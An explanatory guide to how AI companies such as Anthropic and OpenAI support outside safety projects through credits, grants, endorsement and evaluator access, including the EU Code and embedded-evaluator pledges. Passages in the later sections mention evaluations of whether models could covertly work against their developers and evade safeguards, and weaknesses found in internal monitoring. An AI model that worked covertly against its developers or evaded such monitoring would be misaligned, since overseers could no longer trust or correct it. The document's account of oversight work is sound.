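# How AI companies support outside safety projects: credits, grants, endorsement and contact with safety teams

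## The kinds of support and who can ask for them

Several companies that develop large AI models also support safety work by people they do not employ. This work ranges from academic papers on how models behave to free software that other developers use to block harmful requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, take applications from researchers and from the maintainers of open-source software (software whose code anyone may read, use and change). According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026), Google, Microsoft and Meta also fund or host outside researchers through fellowships, residencies and academic partnerships, which are not always labelled as safety programs.

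An outside safety project may want resources, endorsement or coordination from an AI company. Resources are money or credits (prepaid use of the company's products). Endorsement is a public statement or act by which the company vouches for the project. Coordination means working with a safety team, the staff who test models, set safeguards or handle reports of harmful behaviour. Companies mostly offer these through separate channels with separate rules, so a project that gets one should not plan on getting the others.

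In an imaginary project, two volunteers maintain an open-source test suite for safety filters, the software that screens a model's inputs and outputs. The suite checks whether the filters catch harmful requests. The volunteers have not set up a company or a charity.

### Tokens, developers and clouds

The volunteers' program sends their test requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model on the company's computers and receive its answers. Companies usually measure this traffic in tokens. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes tokens as small pieces of text, code or image that a model takes in or produces.

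Input and output tokens can have different prices. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of a scheme to secure critical software, lists Claude Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Suppose the suite holds 10,000 test requests of 200 tokens each and the model answers each with 400 tokens. One run then uses 2 million input tokens and 4 million output tokens, which at those rates costs $50 plus $500. Anthropic kept this model off general sale, so the volunteers could not have bought it, but the same calculation works for any other model. Rerunning the suite after every change to a filter soon becomes expensive.

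Two kinds of company can bill outside safety projects. Model developers train models and sell access to them. Cloud providers rent out computers, storage and related services, and may also resell other companies' models. For example, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview through its own API and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Hindustan Times reported from Anthropic's prospectus that Amazon and Google have invested in the company, and that all three cloud providers sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it.

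The distinction matters to an applicant because credits can be spent with only one seller. API credits are prepaid use of a company's AI models through its API. Cloud credits are prepaid use of a cloud provider's computers, storage and services. If the volunteers want to test a filter that runs on an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), they need computers to run it, which a model developer's API credits will not pay for.

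### Why credits are cheaper to give than cash

Giving $1,000 in credits costs a company less than giving $1,000 in cash, because the company pays only for the computing used to produce the answers, and only if the recipient uses the credits.

The size of the saving depends on the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. OpenAI's gross margin fell to 33% in 2025, and Anthropic expected 40% for the same year, according to *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* (Muppidi, 2026). At those margins, $1,000 of credits would cost OpenAI about $670 and Anthropic about $600. Epoch AI, in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, calculated a similar margin of around 30% from $6 billion of revenue and $4 billion of computing for running models. It also gave 70–80% as typical for other software businesses, so a free licence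 from an ordinary software firm costs the giver much less, relative to its price, than free use of an AI model.

The gap has probably widened since. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. That figure includes training new models as well as serving customers, so serving alone must have cost less than 55 cents per dollar of sales, on average.

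The cost of particular credits can be above or below the average. A company that is short of computing capacity may have to turn away paying customers to honour free credits, and it then gives up closer to the full price. The same is true if the recipient would otherwise have paid. Credits that expire unused cost the company nothing.

Anthropic's recent giving has been mostly in credits. In Project Glasswing it committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations. Its later fund for open-source security, announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), consists of $35 million in credits. At 55 cents of computing per dollar of credit, the fund would cost the company about $19 million at most.

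Anthropic nevertheless calls the awards from that fund "grants", and OpenAI uses the same word for its research credits. In the stricter sense, a grant is money, which can cover salaries and other costs that credits cannot. Applicants should check what an award consists of before budgeting around its stated value.

### What credits cannot buy

Under OpenAI's *Service credit terms*, recipients cannot redeem credits for money or transfer them, and can spend them only on the service for which OpenAI issued them. Credits normally expire after a year. Anyone who tries to sell or give them away risks losing their account. Promotional credits do not cover sales tax on the usage they pay for.

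So the volunteers could run their suite on credits for months and still be unable to pay anyone to maintain it. Credits also won't pay for an independent audit of the code or a lawyer to advise on whether they may publish a large collection of harmful prompts. A large credit award may help very little if a project mainly lacks people's time, as much volunteer-run software does.

Cash can cover those costs, but the cash gifts on record here went to established organisations. Anthropic gave $4 million to the Apache Software Foundation and, through the Linux Foundation, to two open-source security initiatives. It also agreed to give $1.5 million over two years to the Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Python programming language. The foundation said the money would pay for security work and also sustain its core activities (announcement reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic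 invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation*). API credits could not fund those core activities. Companies also pool money, as seven companies and company units did for grants that the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in March 2026.

### One kind of support does not bring the others

Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes the clearest case. Successful applicants get free API credits for the company's standard models. They do not get access to models or versions that ordinary customers cannot use, and they must still follow the usage policy, the company's rules on what customers may do with its models.

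That limit matters a great deal to the two volunteers because their suite sends harmful requests on purpose. If too many of their prompts break the rules, Anthropic's enforcement staff will treat the account like any other. OpenAI also holds researchers with free credits to its usage policies, and directs those who think it suspended them by mistake to appeal through its help centre.

Anthropic offers more support outside its credit programme. A researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to start an internal approval process for an exemption. Someone who studies jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) can apply to the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic also gives a very small number of partners access to nonpublic models so they can test them before release. Applying for credits does not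 guarantee contact with the company, since it does not reply to applicants it turns down.

Funding is also separate from access. Fellows in OpenAI's safety fellowship get a monthly stipend, computing support and a mentor, but no access to the company's internal systems. A biologist who needs a model with looser restrictions has to use a different scheme, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls, among other things, before admitting them.

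Free usage is easy to mistake for endorsement because it often comes with publicity. Under Anthropic's *Claude for Open Source Terms and Conditions*, open-source maintainers who accept a free Claude subscription let Anthropic name them and their projects in public, but Anthropic does not promise to vouch for anyone's software. Recipients can publicise the award too. FOSS Force (2026) covered plans by the team behind immudb, an open-source database, to use Claude under the programme, and quoted the chief technology officer of Codenotary, which develops immudb.

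Such coverage does not imply that Anthropic has examined the software and approves of it, though a reader could easily think so. Under the selection rules, Anthropic looks mainly at how widely others rely on a project and at what the applicant has contributed. It may weigh the quality of those contributions, but the terms include no test of whether a safety tool works. If the volunteers won a subscription, they could truthfully say that Anthropic supports their maintenance work, but not that it has found their test suite accurate. The association might also make them look less independent of Anthropic, whose filters they test.

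Project Glasswing gave its partners several kinds of support at once: credits, access to a nonpublic model, a channel for sharing findings and a public mention. But Anthropic chose those partners, including Apple, Cisco and JPMorganChase, and it extended access to about 40 other organisations because they build or maintain critical software. Participants were to pay by the token once the credits ran out.

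### Four kinds of applicant

The kinds of support open to a project depend less on its merit, and more on the legal and institutional position of the people running it, than one might expect.

University and institute researchers have the widest choice. To get research credits from OpenAI, an individual must be currently affiliated with an academic institution or other research organisation, according to the company's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. OpenAI checks that the institution is genuine, and researchers who change employer must reapply. Anthropic lists no required affiliation, but it asks for details of the team and topic and wants work on safety questions that it considers a high priority. OpenAI also has a newer offer for academics of free ChatGPT access with training and hands-on help, which R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* distinguishes from the API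 credits.

Nonprofits qualify for OpenAI's research credits only if they do research. OpenAI explicitly excludes operational support, so a charity could get credits to study how often filters miss threats of violence, but not to run its helpline. A nonprofit is much better placed than an individual to get cash, since it can sign an agreement, hold the money and account for its spending.

An incorporated startup can also sign agreements and hold money, but it fits few of the research schemes unless research is a large part of its work. Startup credits tend to come through investors and business partners. Gupta reports in *OpenAI for Startups*, a third-party directory page, that OpenAI no longer offers startup credits and that earlier ones came indirectly, for example through a partnership with the payments company Ramp and arrangements with venture capital firms. This page is weak evidence,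 so founders may want to check with the companies directly.

The last kind of applicant is an unincorporated group of open-source maintainers, such as the two volunteers. They don't need a company to apply. Anthropic accepts applications for Claude subscriptions only from individuals, so a startup's employee can apply in their own name but the startup cannot. Applicants must also show recent public activity and an established account on GitHub, the site where many developers publish code, as well as evidence that their software is important. Anthropic's *Thank you for everything you ship* lists several ways to show this, including the number of other projects that depend on the software, its downloads and its outside contributors.

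OpenAI's *Codex for Open Source Program Terms* asks for similar evidence and for proof of the applicant's role in the project, but not for incorporation. Both companies invite maintainers who don't meet the usual criteria to apply anyway if other software depends on their work, as OpenAI does in *Codex for Open Source*. The maintainers of a new test suite with few users would have to rely on the companies to make this exception.

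Being unincorporated does make some support harder to get. A Claude subscription belongs to one person, who may not share it, so the two volunteers would each need a successful application. Research credits are more flexible, because Anthropic lets a team use a single account. Grants are harder to receive than either, because a group with no legal existence generally cannot hold a bank account in its own name. The volunteers would have to take the grant as personal income or find an incorporated body willing to receive it for them.

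| Channel | What it gives | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Research credits | Use of a developer's public models through its API | At OpenAI, researchers with an institutional affiliation and nonprofits that do research; at Anthropic, people working on safety topics it considers a high priority |
| Startup and maintainer credits | API credits or a subscription, for building or maintaining software | Startups, often by way of an investor or partner; individual maintainers of open-source projects that others rely on |
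| Grants and fellowships | Money; fellowships may add computing and a mentor | For grants, mainly organisations able to sign for and hold the money; for fellowships, individuals |
| Endorsement | The company's public word for a project | No application route in the programmes above; the company decides whom to vouch for |
| Contact with safety teams | Staff who can receive findings; in some cases an exemption from the usage policy or a nonpublic model | Researchers who already work with an employee, bug bounty applicants, and testing partners whom the company selects |

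## What companies' published commitments promise to outside projects

None of AI companies' main public commitments gives an outside safety project a right to credits, money or endorsement. They do offer outsiders rewards for reporting flaws, and they give a few expert bodies chosen by the companies access to nonpublic models and internal records.

A published commitment is any public text, enforceable or not, in which a company says what it will do about safety. Governments arranged some of these commitments, and companies wrote others on their own. Several concern external evaluators, who are people or organisations outside the company that test its models for dangerous abilities or behaviour.

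| Commitment | Who made it | What outsiders get | Who can enforce it | Kept so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | Bounties, contests or prizes for reporting flaws | No enforcer named | Unevenly: eight of the 16 scored zero on outside reporting at the end of 2024 |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, more later | Encouragement to report flaws, and "appropriate" transparency | No enforcer named | At least eight of the first 16 have published the safety framework they promised |
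| Companies' own safety frameworks | Each company for itself | Work as a tester or reviewer, if the company wants one | Mostly the company; for the largest developers, also California's attorney general | Varies, and companies can rewrite the text |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Signatories including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta | Free model access and protection from retaliation, for evaluators the company admits | The European Commission, through the AI Act | Unclear |
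| Embedded-evaluator pledges, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Employee-level access for chosen evaluators | Nobody | Anthropic: largely, for one evaluator. OpenAI: in part |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Work as an auditor or evaluator, if chosen | Nobody | Anthropic and OpenAI have named evaluators |

### The White House and Seoul commitments

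In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The fourth commitment matters most to outside projects. In the official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies agree to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who responsibly disclose weaknesses, or to add AI systems to their existing bug bounties. The companies decide how much to pay and which flaws count. Someone who reports a flaw might earn a reward, but the two volunteers could not use this clause to ask for help building the suite that finds the flaws.

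The companies also agreed to have outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming, but did not say which outsiders. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are broader and vaguer. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists most of the companies above as signatories, along with Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu.ai of China. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories again said they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws,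 and that their approach to safety would be "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments", which leaves each company to decide what is appropriate.

The most concrete promise companies made at Seoul was to publish a safety framework, a document on how each will handle severe risks from its models. They have kept this promise fairly well. A list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes frameworks from Seoul signatories Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

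Companies were slower to give outsiders access. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute this access. A small project with no agreement would probably not get access sooner than a government body.

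The private evaluator METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no special access afterwards, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch. METR's website, quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, said that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had given it some nonpublic access and computing credits, but that it had no formal arrangements with them. The companies could therefore have stopped the credits without breaking any promise.

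### How companies scored on the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked all 16 signatories against the 2023 text. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using wording from the commitments. A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

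Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, came last with 13%.

Companies did much worse on outside reporting, where the average was 34% and eight of the 16 scored zero. This commitment had only two indicators: whether a company had set up bounties, contests or prizes, and whether it had included AI systems in an existing bug bounty. The 34% average means that the companies earned 11 of 32 possible points, so of the eight that scored above zero, three must have met both indicators and five must have met one.

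These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company could keep a commitment and still score zero. This is a serious problem for some other commitments, such as protecting models from theft, where companies have good reasons to keep their methods secret. But a bounty works only if people know about it, as Wang and colleagues point out, so a zero for outside reporting is fairly good evidence that a company had no such scheme for its AI systems.

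The high scores need more caution because some of the commitments are so vague that the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct worked against the commitment. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children for its work with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI's score of 83% therefore doesn't mean that it strictly kept 83% of its promises.

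The study also includes little on access for independent researchers, because the White House commitments barely mention it. The nearest evidence is on sharing information with government, where only OpenAI and Anthropic scored, because both had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute assess their models directly. An earlier review, which the journalist Melissa Heikkilä published in MIT Technology Review in 2024, relied on answers from six of the first seven signatories. According to Wang and colleagues, it also contained less evidence of progress on outside reporting than on technical measures such as red-teaming.

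Companies have done a good deal since the end of 2024, particularly with external evaluators, and the scores reflect none of it.

### Companies' own frameworks and principles

A company's safety framework is mostly a set of instructions for its own staff. It lists the dangerous abilities they should test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards they need before the company trains or releases a more capable model. Outsiders serve as testers or advisers, usually when the company thinks it needs them. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it will work with third-party testers if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing and suitable testing is available and feasible. Microsoft's framework of the same year also involves outside experts as appropriate. None of the frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and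 OpenAI sets up a fund or credit scheme that an outside project could apply to.

General statements of principle sound friendlier but commit the companies to even less. OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it would actively cooperate with other research and policy institutions. Google's 2025 AI principles mention collaboration with researchers in industry and academia. Neither company said there whom it would work with or what it would provide, so it would be hard to show that either had failed to do what it said.

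Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows more clearly what role outsiders can have. Since version 3.0, from February 2026, the policy has relied on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic makes its case about the dangers of its models. In May, METR (2026) published a review of a section of one of these reports, on whether Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR published both the original review and an updated version, explained how they differed, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report as anticipated in the updated version. METR then reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report, in October and November.

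That is real outside scrutiny, and it has continued from one report to the next. But the work requires specialists who can judge a long technical argument based partly on confidential evidence. The two volunteers' test suite could conceivably supply a result that such a review cites, but it would not get them invited to write a review.

A company can also rewrite its own framework. Anthropic's first version of the policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each level. In it, the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the current policy did not publicly define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated and pointed to an October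 2024 revision. The company later added that the policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered detailed "warning sign evaluations", which were still missing.

Anthropic had published its revisions but did not explicitly note the removal of that promise in its main version history. Anyone who plans to rely on a clause in a company's framework should check the current version and keep a dated copy.

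SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties from those that don't. Developers may still amend their frameworks if they publish their reasons. The law does not give outside projects the right to sue over a broken promise.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the most specific promises to outside testers. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission can enforce with fines. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused.

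The provisions on outsiders are in the safety and security chapter, which applies to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones. Besides running their own tests, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test such a model. They can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they looked early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one.

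Once a model is on the market, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that are similarly safe to others are again exempt. Signatories must publish the criteria they will use to judge evaluators' applications.

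The Code also bars signatories from taking legal or technical action against these evaluators, such as suing them or closing their accounts, for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

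For a project like the volunteers' suite, the Code is better than anything in the White House or Seoul texts. It offers free usage, access to a model with few safeguards, and a limited safe harbour, which is a promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test in good faith under stated rules. Qualifying is hard because the Code does not say how many evaluators are adequate or how much access they need, and the company applies its own selection criteria. The safe harbour covers only the evaluators a company selects, so someone who buys ordinary API access and sends harmful prompts probably can't rely on it.

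### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further than any of these texts. Anthropic pledged to embed external evaluators with employee-level access, so outsiders would work inside the company and see roughly what its staff see. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

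On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft were not among the signatories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave
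- an internal team that checks those controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces the Accord's short clause on outsiders, which says each company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended. A company could comply by using one evaluator and without letting anyone publish the results. The clause does not specify how much access the evaluator gets. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The Accord also imposes no new legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding.

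So the Accord binds more companies than the September pledges but requires much less of them. This matters in judging what Anthropic and OpenAI have done since, because an arrangement can satisfy the Accord but not the pledge.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

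Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
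|---|---|---|
| First | What a narrowly defined investigation needs | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can dispute in public |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said that after the review it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

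Anthropic's standard for evaluators is stricter than its first tier. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) summarises four conditions the company set for evaluating the most advanced models: expertise, financial and operational independence from the company, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. An evaluator that needs Anthropic's approval to publish does not meet the fourth condition. Small projects could also fail the second. If the volunteers came to depend on Anthropic's credits to run their suite, they might no longer count as independent.

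Anthropic seems to have largely kept its pledge, though with only one evaluator so far. The terms were apparently hard to reach. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. METR's reviews of the August risk report came out on 20 October and 5 November, so much of that work probably predates the new access. METR's upcoming report will be a better test than the announcement. In a later version of the story, Reuters quoted METR as saying that the report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work".

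Much has changed since METR's pilot in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought for the pilot, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies could approve which nonpublic evidence appeared in the public report. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it also offered them a "silent exit option", and that some interesting details were removed from the text without a note to readers. But Google and Meta gave this access before any of the September promises, so a company that has made no pledge may still agree to it.

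#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced its arrangement a month after Anthropic. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, it named four organisations, each with a defined task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work:

- Apollo Research is examining whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
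- Goodfire is analysing models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish them.
- METR is running two assessments, on alignment (whether models behave as intended) and on monitoring, both focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce is looking for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment after training.

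OpenAI gives each group access based on what its task requires. This can include source code, training data, unreleased model versions, and discussions with the staff responsible. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will work on site for six weeks.

Critics replied that this was much less than an employee has. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman had promised. The full article, which Head Topics reposted, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four groups really seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI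 has approved in advance. Its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. This loosens the restriction but does not help employees who want to raise a concern without the company knowing, and these employees may be the most useful to an evaluator.

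Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot and its choice of evaluators, but concluded that it does not meet Altman's pledge of 12 September. He noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, which he found plausible, and did not mention the pledge. On the published terms he seems to be right, because a six-week project with a fixed scope does not let outsiders look around as employees can. Such a project can still turn up important problems. In October METR reported that one of its staff and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring in three weeks.

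### The nearest wording to a promise of credits or endorsement

Anthropic comes closest to promising free usage in an undated statement of its safety practices. It says there that it lets researchers who work on safety or on AI's effects on society use Claude through "a special research access program", and that it has done so in select cases since 2022. Anthropic does not specify an amount or criteria in the statement, or guarantee access to researchers who fit the description. The credit programme has its own rules, but Anthropic also chooses whom to admit under those.

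The EU Code comes closer, because signatories agree to give some independent evaluators free access. But a project has no claim to that access until a company accepts the project, and the access is for testing that company's models. It would not cover a project that wanted free usage to build a general safety tool or to test a competitor's filters.

The last of the 2023 White House commitments comes closest to a promise of funding. In it, the companies said they would support initiatives that train students and workers, and others that "help citizens understand the nature, capabilities, and limitations, and impact of the technology". A project that explains AI risks to the public could reasonably claim to fit the second description. But the text does not specify that support means money, and Wang and colleagues found that none of the 16 companies had documented enough to earn the point for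 this commitment.

These texts contain almost nothing about endorsement, and none requires a company to recommend, certify or publicise an outside safety tool. A company that names an organisation as its evaluator vouches for that organisation's competence, at least implicitly, but the company chooses whom to name.

The volunteers could still use the commitments in an application. If their suite exposes a serious flaw in a filter, they can cite the company's promise to encourage outside reporting and ask where to send the finding. If the company has signed the EU Code, they can ask for its published criteria for external evaluators and apply under those. The commitments don't cover credits for maintaining the suite, so in requesting those the volunteers would do better to explain how the suite could help the company's own safety work.

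## Model credits for safety research

OpenAI and Anthropic each give selected safety researchers about $1,000 in API credits. That is enough to run a suite of short tests many times, but it may cover only one or two runs if each test is a long, multi-step task. Thinking Machines Lab, which releases open-weight models, offered up to $50,000 in credits in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), but the deadline for that round has passed.

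| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Thinking Machines Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to $1,000 | $1,000, or more in rare cases | Up to $50,000 |
| Who may apply | Researchers with an institutional affiliation; nonprofits that do research | Researchers on safety topics that Anthropic considers a high priority | Adults, alone or for an organisation; no government employees outside academic institutions |
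| What the credits buy | Use of any public OpenAI model | Use of standard Claude models through the API | Training of open-weight models on the company's Tinker service |
| Review | March, June, September and December | First Monday of each month | Once, after a deadline of 25 September 2026 |
| Wait for credits after a decision | Up to four or six weeks, depending on the page | None stated | Up to 30 days after the recipient accepts and sends the paperwork |
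| Expiry | 12 months | None stated | 12 months |
| Publication | Welcome, with no approval step stated | No terms stated | Needs the company's written approval in most cases |
| Date of these terms | June to August 2026 | March 2026 | August 2026 |

### OpenAI's Researcher Access Program

The two volunteers can't apply to OpenAI on their own because they have no research affiliation. They could look for a university researcher who wants to use their suite and would apply for a joint project. OpenAI encourages early-stage researchers and is especially interested in people with limited money and institutional support, so a doctoral student might be a better partner than a professor with a large budget.

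OpenAI's lists of topics vary by page, but all include alignment, fairness and model misuse. The grants portal adds interpretability (how models work internally) and robustness, while OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* omits those two and adds economic impacts and human–AI interaction, among others. The differences probably don't matter much, since OpenAI also invites proposals on other questions. The suite fits best under misuse, where OpenAI asks what kinds of red-teaming could help developers deploy models responsibly.

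Someone who applies to OpenAI just after a quarterly review may wait three months for the next one, then up to six weeks for the credits. OpenAI does not extend or renew awards, but recipients can submit a new application that describes their progress. A project that needs $1,000 every year could get it more than once, but it can't count on a second award.

Recipients with new accounts may also face rate limits, which cap how much they can send in a given time. They may have to register a payment card before requesting a higher limit. OpenAI places a temporary $5 hold on the card to verify it, but still deducts usage from the credits.

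OpenAI's publication terms are fairly generous. Under its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research on its API and does not ask to approve papers before publication. It asks researchers to report any safety or security problem immediately through its disclosure programme. If a paper concerns security or misuse, OpenAI may "take appropriate actions to protect our users", which could presumably include blocking the method the paper describes.

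This policy looks old. Its suggested wording for authors who used AI still refers to GPT-3, and it states that OpenAI will contact only successful applicants, whereas under the newer FAQ everyone gets an email after the review. Under the policy, social media posts of model outputs should also leave out anything that breaks OpenAI's content rules, so the volunteers should be careful about posting harmful answers from their tests, even if a paper could discuss them.

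### Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program

Anthropic's programme is quicker and requires less of applicants, but Anthropic tells them less about how it decides. It does not list the safety topics it considers a high priority, so applicants have to infer them from its published research. It reviews applications once a month and sometimes receives thousands in a week. Applicants who hear nothing soon after the first Monday of the month can assume they were rejected.

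An earlier version of Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes?* asked researchers to email a few sentences about their plans and promised a reply within a few business days. Anthropic substantially revised the programme in July 2024. People who applied before then, or whose last application was long ago, can now apply again.

The credits don't cover the Claude app or fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data). Researchers who want to repeat an older experiment can ask for access to certain retired models through a separate arrangement, but they pay the standard price. Anthropic does not admit researchers in countries where it doesn't offer Claude.

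This is the most promising of the three programmes for the volunteers. They don't need an institution, they can share one account, and they can apply now. They also lose little by applying, because Anthropic lets applicants buy credits while they wait.

### Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker grants

Thinking Machines Lab offers credits for Tinker, which lets customers fine-tune open-weight models. Researchers can therefore study how training affects a model's safety, as well as how a finished model answers.

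The company suggested several topics in its August announcement. One was whether safeguards can survive further training by someone who wants to remove them. Another was "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated ones. The company also wanted better ways to filter hazardous material out of training data and to estimate the worst that someone could do with a model after its release. It said the list was not exhaustive.

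Applicants to Thinking Machines Lab had to send a one-page summary and the CVs of those involved. According to the lab's *Safety Research Grants*, it would judge proposals on relevance to model safety, chance of success, and how easily others could reproduce and apply the results. It would also check whether a proposed test measures what its designers claim. Successful applicants would get up to six months of support with regular check-ins, which is more contact than OpenAI and Anthropic offer with their credits.

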